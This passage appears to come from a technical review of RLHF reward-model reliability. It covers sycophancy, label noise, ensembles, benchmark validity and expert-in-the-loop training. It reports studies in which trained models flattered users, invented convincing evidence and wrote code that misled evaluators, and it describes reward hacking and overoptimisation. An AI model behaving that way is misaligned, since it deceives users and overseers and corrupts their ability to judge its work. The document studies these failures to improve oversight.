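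Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers cite earlier work in which answers that matched a user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

To see how common the problem is, they added a false belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

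These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and optimisation helped on those prompts. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model favours. It doesn't show that labellers caused the preference for agreement, because the researchers measured only the reward models.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that don't increase this agreement. In the flea-drug example, the penalty on the confident wrong answer would be 0.41 points, which exactly cancels its advantage. But the developer needs a way to detect answers that agree with false beliefs during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

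### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, now long out of date, on tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model read a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each output and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

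The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

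| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

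The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often.

A later attempt to build on this work, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on whether the training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran one of the three settings. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument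 sounded.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When the researchers removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model learned so little, but perhaps not why it got worse. The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

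Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the specialised reward model or the programming experiment, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. So the original finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for those policies, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. It may be a better guide to tasks in which labellers can't check the facts, since their choices would then also depend on how plausible an answer sounds.

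*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports higher approval and less honest language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on human approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

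In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

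A hypothetical example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 0.5 points ahead. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the honest reply leads by 0.1 points. If they make up half, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points. With $\beta$ at 0.05, training divides the odds of the flattering reply by 7.4 in the first case and multiplies them by 7.4 in the second.

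Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

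OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well, and to let some users opt in to early testing. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

This episode is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on paid comparisons. Paid labelers usually compare two outputs under written instructions, whereas ChatGPT users choose whether to rate a single reply and have no instructions. Users are also rating replies about their own questions, marriages or business plans, so flattery is more likely to sway them.

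Whether labellers are paid may matter less than whether they wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels encourage more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share any mistake in it. Some paid comparisons have this problem too. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between replies in their own conversations.

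### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Labellers can also be unsure what they prefer. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people don't notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for one they rejected. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) tested 50 online workers for it in preference labelling.

Fifty workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of these comparisons, a second page asked the worker to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the response the worker had chosen, but four showed the rejected response, labelled as the worker's choice. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91% of them, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected.

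One worker picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer the worker had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

The result suggests that labellers would rarely notice if software recorded their choice incorrectly. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap happened after the worker had chosen. The second page also hid the other response, while professional labelling software often shows both throughout. In 69 of the 200 cases, the worker's reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that many workers remembered something about it. The same workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for training.

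In a separate simulation, Wu flipped a random share of about 160,000 labels and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed much less. These are the figures for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which the model's choice changed |
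|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy hides the damage because it counts only which response scores higher. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer one response and a random fraction $s$ of labels flip, the share of labels in its favour becomes

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

When labelling errors are random, the response most people prefer still gets most of the labels until half of them are wrong. If 90% of people prefer a response, flipping 20% of labels at random lowers its share to 74% and its score advantage from 2.2 to 1.0. The preferred response still scores higher, so with enough data the errors wouldn't change the reward model's accuracy.

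Shrinking every score gap by the same factor does little harm, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and best-of-n would pick the same outputs. The harm comes from pairs whose order changes. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently. By the test labels, about 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancel in the accuracy figure. Some of them may come from retraining alone.

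Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. Picking this way improved the scores less as more labels were wrong, and not at all when 50% were wrong.

The harm from labelling errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Labellers are probably least reliable on the close pairs, so a test with random flips may understate the harm from real mistakes.

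### When averaging helps

A reward model could, however, be more reliable than any of its labellers if their mistakes are independent, because it is trained on many people's preferences. A fixed reward model also gives the same output the same score every time, whereas a labeller may be tired, distracted or careless, and may choose differently on another day.

The table shows the chance that a majority of labelers picks the better answer when each labeler is right 65% of the time and when each is right 40% of the time, as in the flea-drug example.

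| Labelers | Each right 65% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 76% | 32% |
| 25 | 94% | 15% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 2% |

Adding labellers makes the majority nearly certain to be right if each labeller is usually right, and nearly certain to be wrong if each is usually wrong. A reward model averages labels across similar pairs in much the same way.

Most real errors are partly shared. If the errors of any two labelers have a correlation of $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ labelers has an error variance of

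$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

More labelers shrink only the second term. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand labelers are worth about ten independent ones.

Reward models don't always perform as well as labellers' shared errors would allow. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each labeller independently matches a common view with the same probability, that probability is about 84%. A reward model that had averaged out all the noise would therefore match a new labeller's choices about 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of labellers they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than one labeller agreed with another. The 84% estimate is crude because some pairs are much harder to judge than others, but the comparison gives no sign that these reward models were better judges than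 one person.

Some disagreement between labelers is systematic rather than noise. Wu cites work that found systematic differences on more than 30% of examples. Averaging their labels then gives a compromise that may be what nobody wants. Errors can also vary with the labeler's state, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes to audit. If those states vary independently between labelers, the errors will tend to cancel, but a deadline that rushes everyone will bias many labels in the same direction.

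Replacing people with an AI judge removes some human errors, and Shapira and colleagues think their results support doing so. But a single judge repeats its mistakes, so one that labels a million pairs is closer to one labeller than to a million. Judges can also be sycophantic. When Wu told 13 language models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. A judge that labels data seldom faces an argument like that, but it does read prompts in which users state false beliefs.

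Labelers may agree because they are all correct or because they share a mistake, and a developer can't tell which from high agreement alone. Finding a shared mistake takes evidence from outside the group, such as a known correct answer.

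## When and where human judgment is still needed

Outside evidence about a reward model's mistakes is expensive, so a developer has to decide when to stop trusting the model during training and which outputs to send to people. Both decisions would be easy if an automatic signal showed where the reward model was wrong. The usual candidates are disagreement among several reward models, accuracy on a public benchmark, and a model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

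### Disagreement among several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. If one model overrates the output, the others may not, so the developer can treat a wide spread of scores as a sign of possible error. To be cautious, the developer can subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which lowers the final score of any output on which the models' scores differ.

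Suppose five reward models score three summaries of the flea post:

| Summary | Five scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Misreports the drug | 3.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.04 |
| Accurate, with the polite ending | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.94 |

The first reward model alone would pick the summary that misreports the drug. The ensemble rejects it because the other four models score it low. But the ensemble then picks the summary with the polite ending, because all five models overrate it by about the same amount, which keeps the penalty for disagreement tiny.

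In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found both effects in real reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On Reddit summaries, the largest models predicted held-out labels 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

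That test did not distinguish the reward models, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Reinforcement learning then increased the disagreement, because it moved the policy towards outputs that the preference labels barely covered.

Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their mistakes and tended to overrate outputs that one of them had selected. This weakens a test by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which used two reward models with the same pretraining, trained on separate halves of the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues think the test may have understated reward hacking because of the shared pretraining.

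Ensembles improved the results. With best-of-n on the Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Using five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. These win rates came from a bigger reward model trained on the same labels, so they may be too high. PaLM 2's judgments of the policies trained with reinforcement learning showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy diverged further from its starting point.

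The researchers then looked for habits that the policies had picked up despite the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to answers that showed the habit, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

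Pretraining several models from scratch is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper ensembles, including some with several small output layers on one network. These save money by sharing pretraining, but shared pretraining also made the T5 models' mistakes alike. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs for labelling using 100 small components that also share a single network. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that such designs may be just as confident about unfamiliar outputs.

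Some newer methods use disagreement during training instead of treating it as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight when the ensemble's scores disagree or when human annotators disagreed. That would help with the summary that misreports the drug, but it would do little about the polite ending if both the reward models and the annotators consistently rate it highly.

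### Does benchmark accuracy predict success in training?

Many developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hard benchmark and tests whether scores on it predict anything useful. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the best model listed scored 84.1%.

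The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning, reward models with different benchmark scores can produce similarly good policies. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy against 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

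Policies often failed to improve when the reward model was built on a different base model from theirs, even with some reward models that had top benchmark scores. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own base model with a good reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model.

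Even these results depend on some outside checking, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run. A developer without outside tests would not know which checkpoint was best.

An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers part of an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a score of 0 and every plausible summary a score between 0.90 and 0.91, all in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but the policy almost never writes gibberish, so it gets nearly the same reward whatever it does and has little to learn from.

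Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to write. As it shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, and the real slowdown can be worse.

To test this, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard. They varied how many of the training labels covered the policy's own outputs. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six:

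| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half the labels on the policy's outputs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| No labels on the policy's outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the flawed proxies worked better than training directly on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

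The negative figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy still matters because inaccurate reward models are more open to reward hacking in longer runs. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model most increased the scores it gave, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between policies.

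The last two columns are probably the most useful for a developer deciding how far to trust a reward model. The model with no labels on the policy's outputs would look like the best of the trained models on a benchmark made from other models' outputs, but it was right only 59% of the time on the outputs it had to score. A benchmark can help rule out bad reward models, but testing whether this reward model still works for this policy requires labels on the policy's current outputs.

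### Finding the labels most likely to be wrong

A developer can have people label random outputs or only those that a model has probably judged wrongly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the wrong judgments. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every pair in both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and the Reddit summaries. Then they trained a reward model on those labels and looked for labels that conflicted with its scores.

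Suppose GPT-4o prefers Summary A to Summary B, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2. The reward model has learned from all of GPT-4o's labels, and this one doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label, then treated them differently according to their position:

- They kept the labels with the strongest agreement, down to a bend in the curve of sorted score gaps.
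- They reversed the labels with the strongest disagreement without asking anyone. If the bend is at a gap of 2 points, these are the pairs with a gap below −2.
- They spent the human labels on the pairs just above that lower cut-off.

They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, sorted the pairs again and repeated the process. To save more human effort, they did all this on a quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest.

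With human labels for 6% of the Anthropic data, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With 7% of the Reddit data, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. The researchers also trained policies with DPO on the resulting labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their outputs with the starting policy's:

| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
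|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly beat random selection here, but the AI labels outweighed the human corrections unless the training data was adjusted. In a separate test on the Anthropic data, accuracy after five rounds was 75.7% with no human labels and 75.8% when human labels were added without adjustment. It was 87.7% with the full method, which repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the doubtful AI labels.

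A bigger problem with the claim that 6% or 7% of the labels is enough is that nobody labelled anything for this experiment, and many of the "human" labels it used had been changed. Xu and colleagues took the labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed those that didn't match the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the Reddit ones.

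The researchers changed the labels because they considered many of the originals to be mistakes, and policies trained on the changed labels did win more often. But the changes removed the cases that are hardest for a reward model to fit, which makes the standard easier for another reward model to learn. Making the changes also used every human label in the dataset. The experiment shows that targeted corrections can cheaply reproduce a cleaned-up set of labels, but not that a developer who starts with no human labels could reach the same quality by collecting 6% of them.

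Like an ensemble, the method also misses consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it, and the wrong labels end up among the trusted ones. Xu and colleagues have people check a few trusted labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. In the Anthropic data that is at most 161 pairs, so a mistake that affects 1% of pairs would turn up once or twice.

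### Dividing the work between people and models

A simpler rule is to accept the model's answer when the model is confident and ask a person otherwise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests several versions of this rule on general questions. One version asks a person only if the model's confidence is below both a threshold and the person's confidence. A question that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person, in which case a human answer adds expense but little benefit. But the researchers first had to adjust both kinds of confidence on 634 items with known answers, so the rule requires labeled items before it can reduce human labeling.

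A reward model can also be confident in a preference without having good evidence for it, as the thresholds for pseudo-labels showed. Uncertainty-aware reward models are meant to distinguish confidence from evidence. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes them as giving each output a range of plausible scores as well as a single estimate.

Suppose a reward model gives Summary A a score of 1.2 and Summary B a score of 0.2, and each score could be off by 0.3. The true gap is then between 0.4 and 1.6, so the chance that a person prefers A is between 60% and 83%. If A is unusual and its score could be off by 1.0, the range is 43% to 91%. The best estimate is 73% in both cases, but the model might have the order wrong only in the second. A developer who can collect only one human label should probably collect it for the second case.

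Even large uncertainty about how two outputs compare may not matter if the policy would never write either one. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes asking people only about the score differences that could change which policy is best. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows at most as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ balances reward against staying close to familiar outputs. If $\beta$ is 1, the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting that bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

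*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another approach, hybrid preference routing, which chooses the whole mixture of human and AI labels instead of judging pairs one at a time. It predicts how well a reward model would do with different mixtures, then picks the best one. Its developers tested it on reward model accuracy and best-of-n but not on reinforcement learning. Given the results from Malik and colleagues, success on those two tests is weak evidence that the method would work for reinforcement learning.

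Human labels can also guide the AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a group of language models labelled each new pair using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. One of the resulting reward models topped the *RewardBench 2* table with 84.1%, though that too is a benchmark result.

None of these methods sends a person the pairs on which every model is confidently wrong. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about cropping photographs, avoided this problem by having people judge every pair. Five AI judges voted on each of the 106,995 pairs of crops, but their votes only determined how many people judged it: two if the vote was unanimous, four if one or two AI judges dissented in certain ways, and six if the vote was close. The people didn't see the votes. This catches mistakes that all the AI judges share, but it takes at least 213,990 human judgments.

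Extra human labellers help only if they don't make the same mistake as the models. *JABER* (2026) addresses labels that people and AI both tend to get wrong, and accounts for that shared bias when choosing the next check on a label. For the question about the flea drug, one vet would help more than several extra labellers who can't look up the answer.

### Training a policy with expert checks

The studies so far treat stopping and selecting as separate problems. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) combines them in one training loop, for tasks where an expert can judge outputs well but has time to judge only a few.

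The two tasks were hard to check automatically. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The expert gave an output a detailed critique and a score out of 100, not a preference label. The proxy, a copy of the policy's starting model, also scored outputs out of 100.

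Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the research plans. Each was much stronger than the model it supervised, as a human expert might be.

The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured every other method by the share of the gain it recovered.

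The researchers then trained each policy against the unimproved proxy, and quality soon peaked and fell. At the peak, the policy had recovered 8% of the possible gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Even these figures depended on the expert, which scored outputs every 50 to 100 steps so the researchers could find the peak.

The full loop with a prompted proxy worked like this:

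1. The policy trained against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. The expert scored 100 of its new outputs.
3. If the average expert score had not fallen significantly, training continued.
4. If it had, the expert critiqued fresh outputs, the researchers used the critiques to improve the proxy, and training resumed from the current policy.

They stopped promptly because they found overoptimization hard to reverse, as Wolf and colleagues had when they continued from a damaged policy.

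To improve the proxy by prompting, the researchers had a strong language model write 10 or 20 candidate grading rubrics based on ten of the expert's critiques, then kept the three that best matched the expert on a separate set of outputs. For fine-tuning, they trained the proxy to write the expert's whole critique before giving a score. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for a decline.

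| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved proxy, stopped at the peak | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| Proxy improved with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

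Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For research plans, they did no better than the unimproved proxy. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable grader may gain less from being told how to grade. Showing the proxy a few examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help either, except when each story prompt had its own examples, which recovered about 35%.

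Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch of critiques. Fine-tuning the Qwen proxy on a small number made it agree with the expert less than it had before training, so even the lightest version started with 3,000 critiques.

The updated proxies could also be reused to train a new policy. When the researchers restarted the story policy from the beginning, a proxy from the second or third round recovered the whole gain, but one from the first round did not. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, a frozen reward model from a successful run failed to train a new agent in some games. The later story proxies had been trained on expert critiques of heavily trained policies, and a language model starting from the same point probably drifts in similar directions each time.

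### Why the reasons for a score helped

In one version for stories, the proxy learned only from the expert's scores. A small added output layer predicted the score directly, as in an ordinary reward model, and training used as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps every time. The proxy trained on full critiques went 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gain.

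In ordinary RLHF, the reward model isn't given the labeller's reasons. It has to infer from many other pairs whether Summary A lost because of the drug, the length or the tone, while a critique describes the problem directly. The proxy learned just as well from critiques without scores, so most of the information seems to be in the text.

However, some of the robustness may come from writing a critique before scoring rather than from the richer feedback. The proxy trained on critiques wrote one for each new output before scoring it, while the other proxy gave a score immediately. The experiment changed the feedback and the scoring method together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

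### When choosing samples made no difference

Ye and Benton also tested whether it matters which outputs the expert critiques. For the rubrics and grading examples, they compared three ways of choosing from about 100 outputs: at random, by how much the proxy's repeated grades of an output varied, and by how much the proxy and the expert disagreed about it. The third method requires the expert to score every output first, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed and only picks the best ones to show the proxy.

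Neither kind of selection beat random choice. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the average results of the selection methods did.

Ye and Benton's result seems to conflict with the large savings that Asghari and colleagues reported and with the results of Xu and colleagues, but they were selecting critiques for a prompt, which holds only five or ten. The choice among them may matter less than how well the rubric summarizes them. Asghari and colleagues trained on thousands of selected labels, and Xu and colleagues were correcting mistakes in a dataset rather than teaching a grader. Ye and Benton didn't test selection with fine-tuning, so their result is good evidence against spending effort on selecting critiques for prompts but little evidence about larger sets of labels.

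### Predicting whether the proxy will help

It would be useful to know whether a proxy is good enough before training on it. Ye and Benton's measure compares the proxy's advantages with the expert's. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. They trained the policies with an algorithm that uses advantages, so it doesn't matter if the proxy gives higher scores than the expert overall.

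Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt:

| Story | Expert score | Expert advantage | Proxy score | Proxy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −15 | 82 | −2 |
| 2 | 60 | −5 | 80 | −4 |
| 3 | 70 | +5 | 88 | +4 |
| 4 | 80 | +15 | 86 | +2 |

Multiplying each pair of advantages and adding the results gives 30 + 20 + 20 + 30 = 100. Dividing that by the square root of 500 × 40, where 500 and 40 are the sums of the squared advantages, gives a correlation of 0.71. If the proxy's advantages for a second prompt were +4, −2, −4 and +2 and the expert's were the same as before, the correlation would be −0.28. The average over the two prompts would be about 0.21.

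A positive correlation suggests that training will help. Suppose the policy has a 25% chance of producing each of four stories, and one training step changes each chance by a relative 1% per point of proxy advantage. The chances become 24.5%, 24%, 26% and 25.5%. The average expert score then rises from 65 to 65.25, even though training used no expert scores.

The prediction holds only for small steps, and Ye and Benton found that it often indicated further gains while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest this happens because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation was more useful for choosing between similar proxies, such as two rubrics, and for explaining afterwards why a run had failed.

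### What checking costs

Measuring the correlation requires expert labels because the expert's scores are part of it. Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement needs about a thousand labels. They used 800 for stories and 960 for research plans.

Ordinary sampling error accounts for much of this. If the true correlation is 0.4, an estimate from 100 independent outputs has a margin of error of about ±0.16, compared with ±0.05 for 1,000 outputs. The rubrics' correlations differed by only around 0.1, so the rubric that scored highest on 100 labels could easily have been the wrong choice. The actual estimates are less precise than these margins suggest, because the 16 outputs that share each prompt aren't fully independent and the expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points between readings.

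Preference labels also give imprecise estimates when there are few of them. A developer who asks people to compare the current policy with an earlier checkpoint needs about 100 comparisons to estimate a win rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, and about 1,000 to estimate it to within 3.

Checking used most of the expert samples in the rubric experiments. The best story run took about 3,000 samples, although each rubric was based on only ten critiques. Most of the rest went to comparing rubrics and watching for a decline. To watch for a decline, the expert scored 100 of the 3,200 outputs that the story policy produced in every 50 steps, or about 3%.

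If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read and critique a story, training directly on 150,000 expert scores would take 37,500 hours of expert time, which is impractical. The rubric run would take about 750 hours, and measuring the correlation once would take about 200. A large company could pay for that, but it is a lot of expert time for a third of the possible improvement.

The savings may also differ with real experts. Ye and Benton's expert was a single language model with a fixed prompt, so it judged every story by much the same standards. Critiques from several human editors would vary more, so a proxy would probably need more of them. The research plans may have been a particularly easy case, because the expert and the proxy were both Claude models and may already have judged plans similarly. The size of the savings is also uncertain because Ye and Benton ran only one or two random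 seeds for each method, on two tasks, and the point at which a policy started to decline varied between otherwise identical runs.
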